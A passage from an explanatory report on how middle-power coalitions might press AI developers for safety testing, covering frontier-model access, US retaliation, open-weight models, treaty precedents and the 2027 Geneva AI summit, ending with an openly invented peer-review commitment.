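The cost of the delay is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Customers can demand thorough testing if enough of them act together, but even a large coalition would struggle to make a developer slow down. A company might also refuse a demand that is cheap to meet because it fears other countries would make the same demand, or accept an expensive one to keep a rival from taking its customers.

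The benefits would reach beyond the coalition, since a developer that tests a model for customers in Delhi has also tested it for those in Chicago. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that building wholly separate products for such a market isn't feasible. But he still thinks it unrealistic to seek leverage over the great powers, and would rather safety advocates work on how their own countries use AI.

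#### Losing the best models

A developer might withdraw from a country, or the US government might tell it to. In June, Anthropic's Mythos was suspended less than two weeks after the company had extended the model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argues that how much exclusion harms a country depends on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a hospital can switch to another model with little disruption. If it is large and progress is fast, the United States has more reason to restrict its best models, and countries without them fall further behind.

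So market conditions are safest when the frontier premium is small, which may also be when international control of the models is least needed. The June episode weakens the objection somewhat, because the partner countries lost access through an American security decision rather than any rule of their own, and lighter regulation would not have prevented that.

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests that middle powers sign data-centre contracts directly with the companies. If Washington later tried to cut off a partner, companies with billions invested there would lobby for an exception. They might also lobby the host country to drop its audit, so a government would be wise to write the audit into the contract.

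#### Retaliation from Washington

The United States could also respond with tariffs. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* notes that Washington has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. An adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa thought that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that Canada therefore needed a coalition (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

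A large group is harder to punish than one country, but some members have more to lose than others. The United Arab Emirates signed the September declaration and then joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. The United States could offer it chips to leave a coalition, and the other members would struggle to match the offer.

Some members have leverage. Winter-Levy recommends finding positions in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut a country off. The Netherlands has the strongest position because of ASML, which makes chip-making machines. But these machines contain American parts, and withholding the machines would turn a dispute about safety tests into a trade war. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends more modest collective efforts to preserve choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower.

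Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc could threaten to switch to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This threat might help a country that only wants access, but it is awkward for a coalition that wants safety, because the coalition would be punishing a developer for refusing tests by switching to models that may not have passed any.

#### Models that anyone can download

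The Indian Express notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and a coalition can't recall copies already downloaded. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The Paris signatories, who include the model-hosting company Hugging Face, acknowledged this danger but promised no specific action against it.

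A coalition would still have some control over large-scale use. It could bar cloud companies on its territory from offering an untested model to customers, and hosting sites from distributing it. It could also test the model itself, since it would have the weights. A bank in Nairobi would then have a reason to choose a tested model, but a criminal with enough chips could keep using the untested one. For the most dangerous abilities, testing is therefore useful only before publication, which requires the cooperation of the developer or its government.

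#### A regime without the two leaders

The Indian Express warns that rules made without China would create a Western club and lead China to set up a rival bloc with its own standards. It recommends an arrangement that the United States and China could both join later. Letting states join later worked for the Montreal Protocol and the Financial Action Task Force, but the United States was a member of both from the start.

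The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is closer to what the smaller countries are attempting. Canada and Norway helped lead it, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. More than 160 countries joined, and the open trade in these mines almost disappeared. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed a weapon that Russia still had. Finland left the treaty in January 2026, eight months before it led the call on AI.

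Countries with no frontier developers have less to give up, so they would be under less pressure to leave an AI agreement for military reasons. They could establish common tests and regular incident reporting, which American and Chinese companies would have to accept to sell there. But they couldn't stop a secret training run in the United States or China, or make the two governments trust each other.

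### The road to Geneva

The next global AI summit will take place in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape it. Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants stable processes for international dialogue.

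LaForge and Orr want the smaller countries to arrive with a joint safety agenda and clear red lines for frontier development. These countries will have other chances to prepare such an agenda. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that AI will be central to its presidency. At a special summit co-hosted by Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for comparable risk assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

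Red lines would be hard to agree on by June, since the governments at Seoul couldn't produce a list of thresholds in nine months. A review like those of the Financial Action Task Force would be easier to start. Here is an invented version:

> By June 2028, each participating government will let officials from three others examine how it oversees frontier AI. The officials will list the frontier models on sale in the country, which of them an outside body tested before release, and what the government did about any that failed or went untested. The government will publish their report and its reply within 60 days.

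This would need no treaty and no foreign inspectors in laboratories. It would miss models that companies never release, and a government could ignore a bad report unless buyers or other members reacted to it. But the reviewers would still cover American and Chinese models even if neither government took part, because companies sell those models in countries that would take part.
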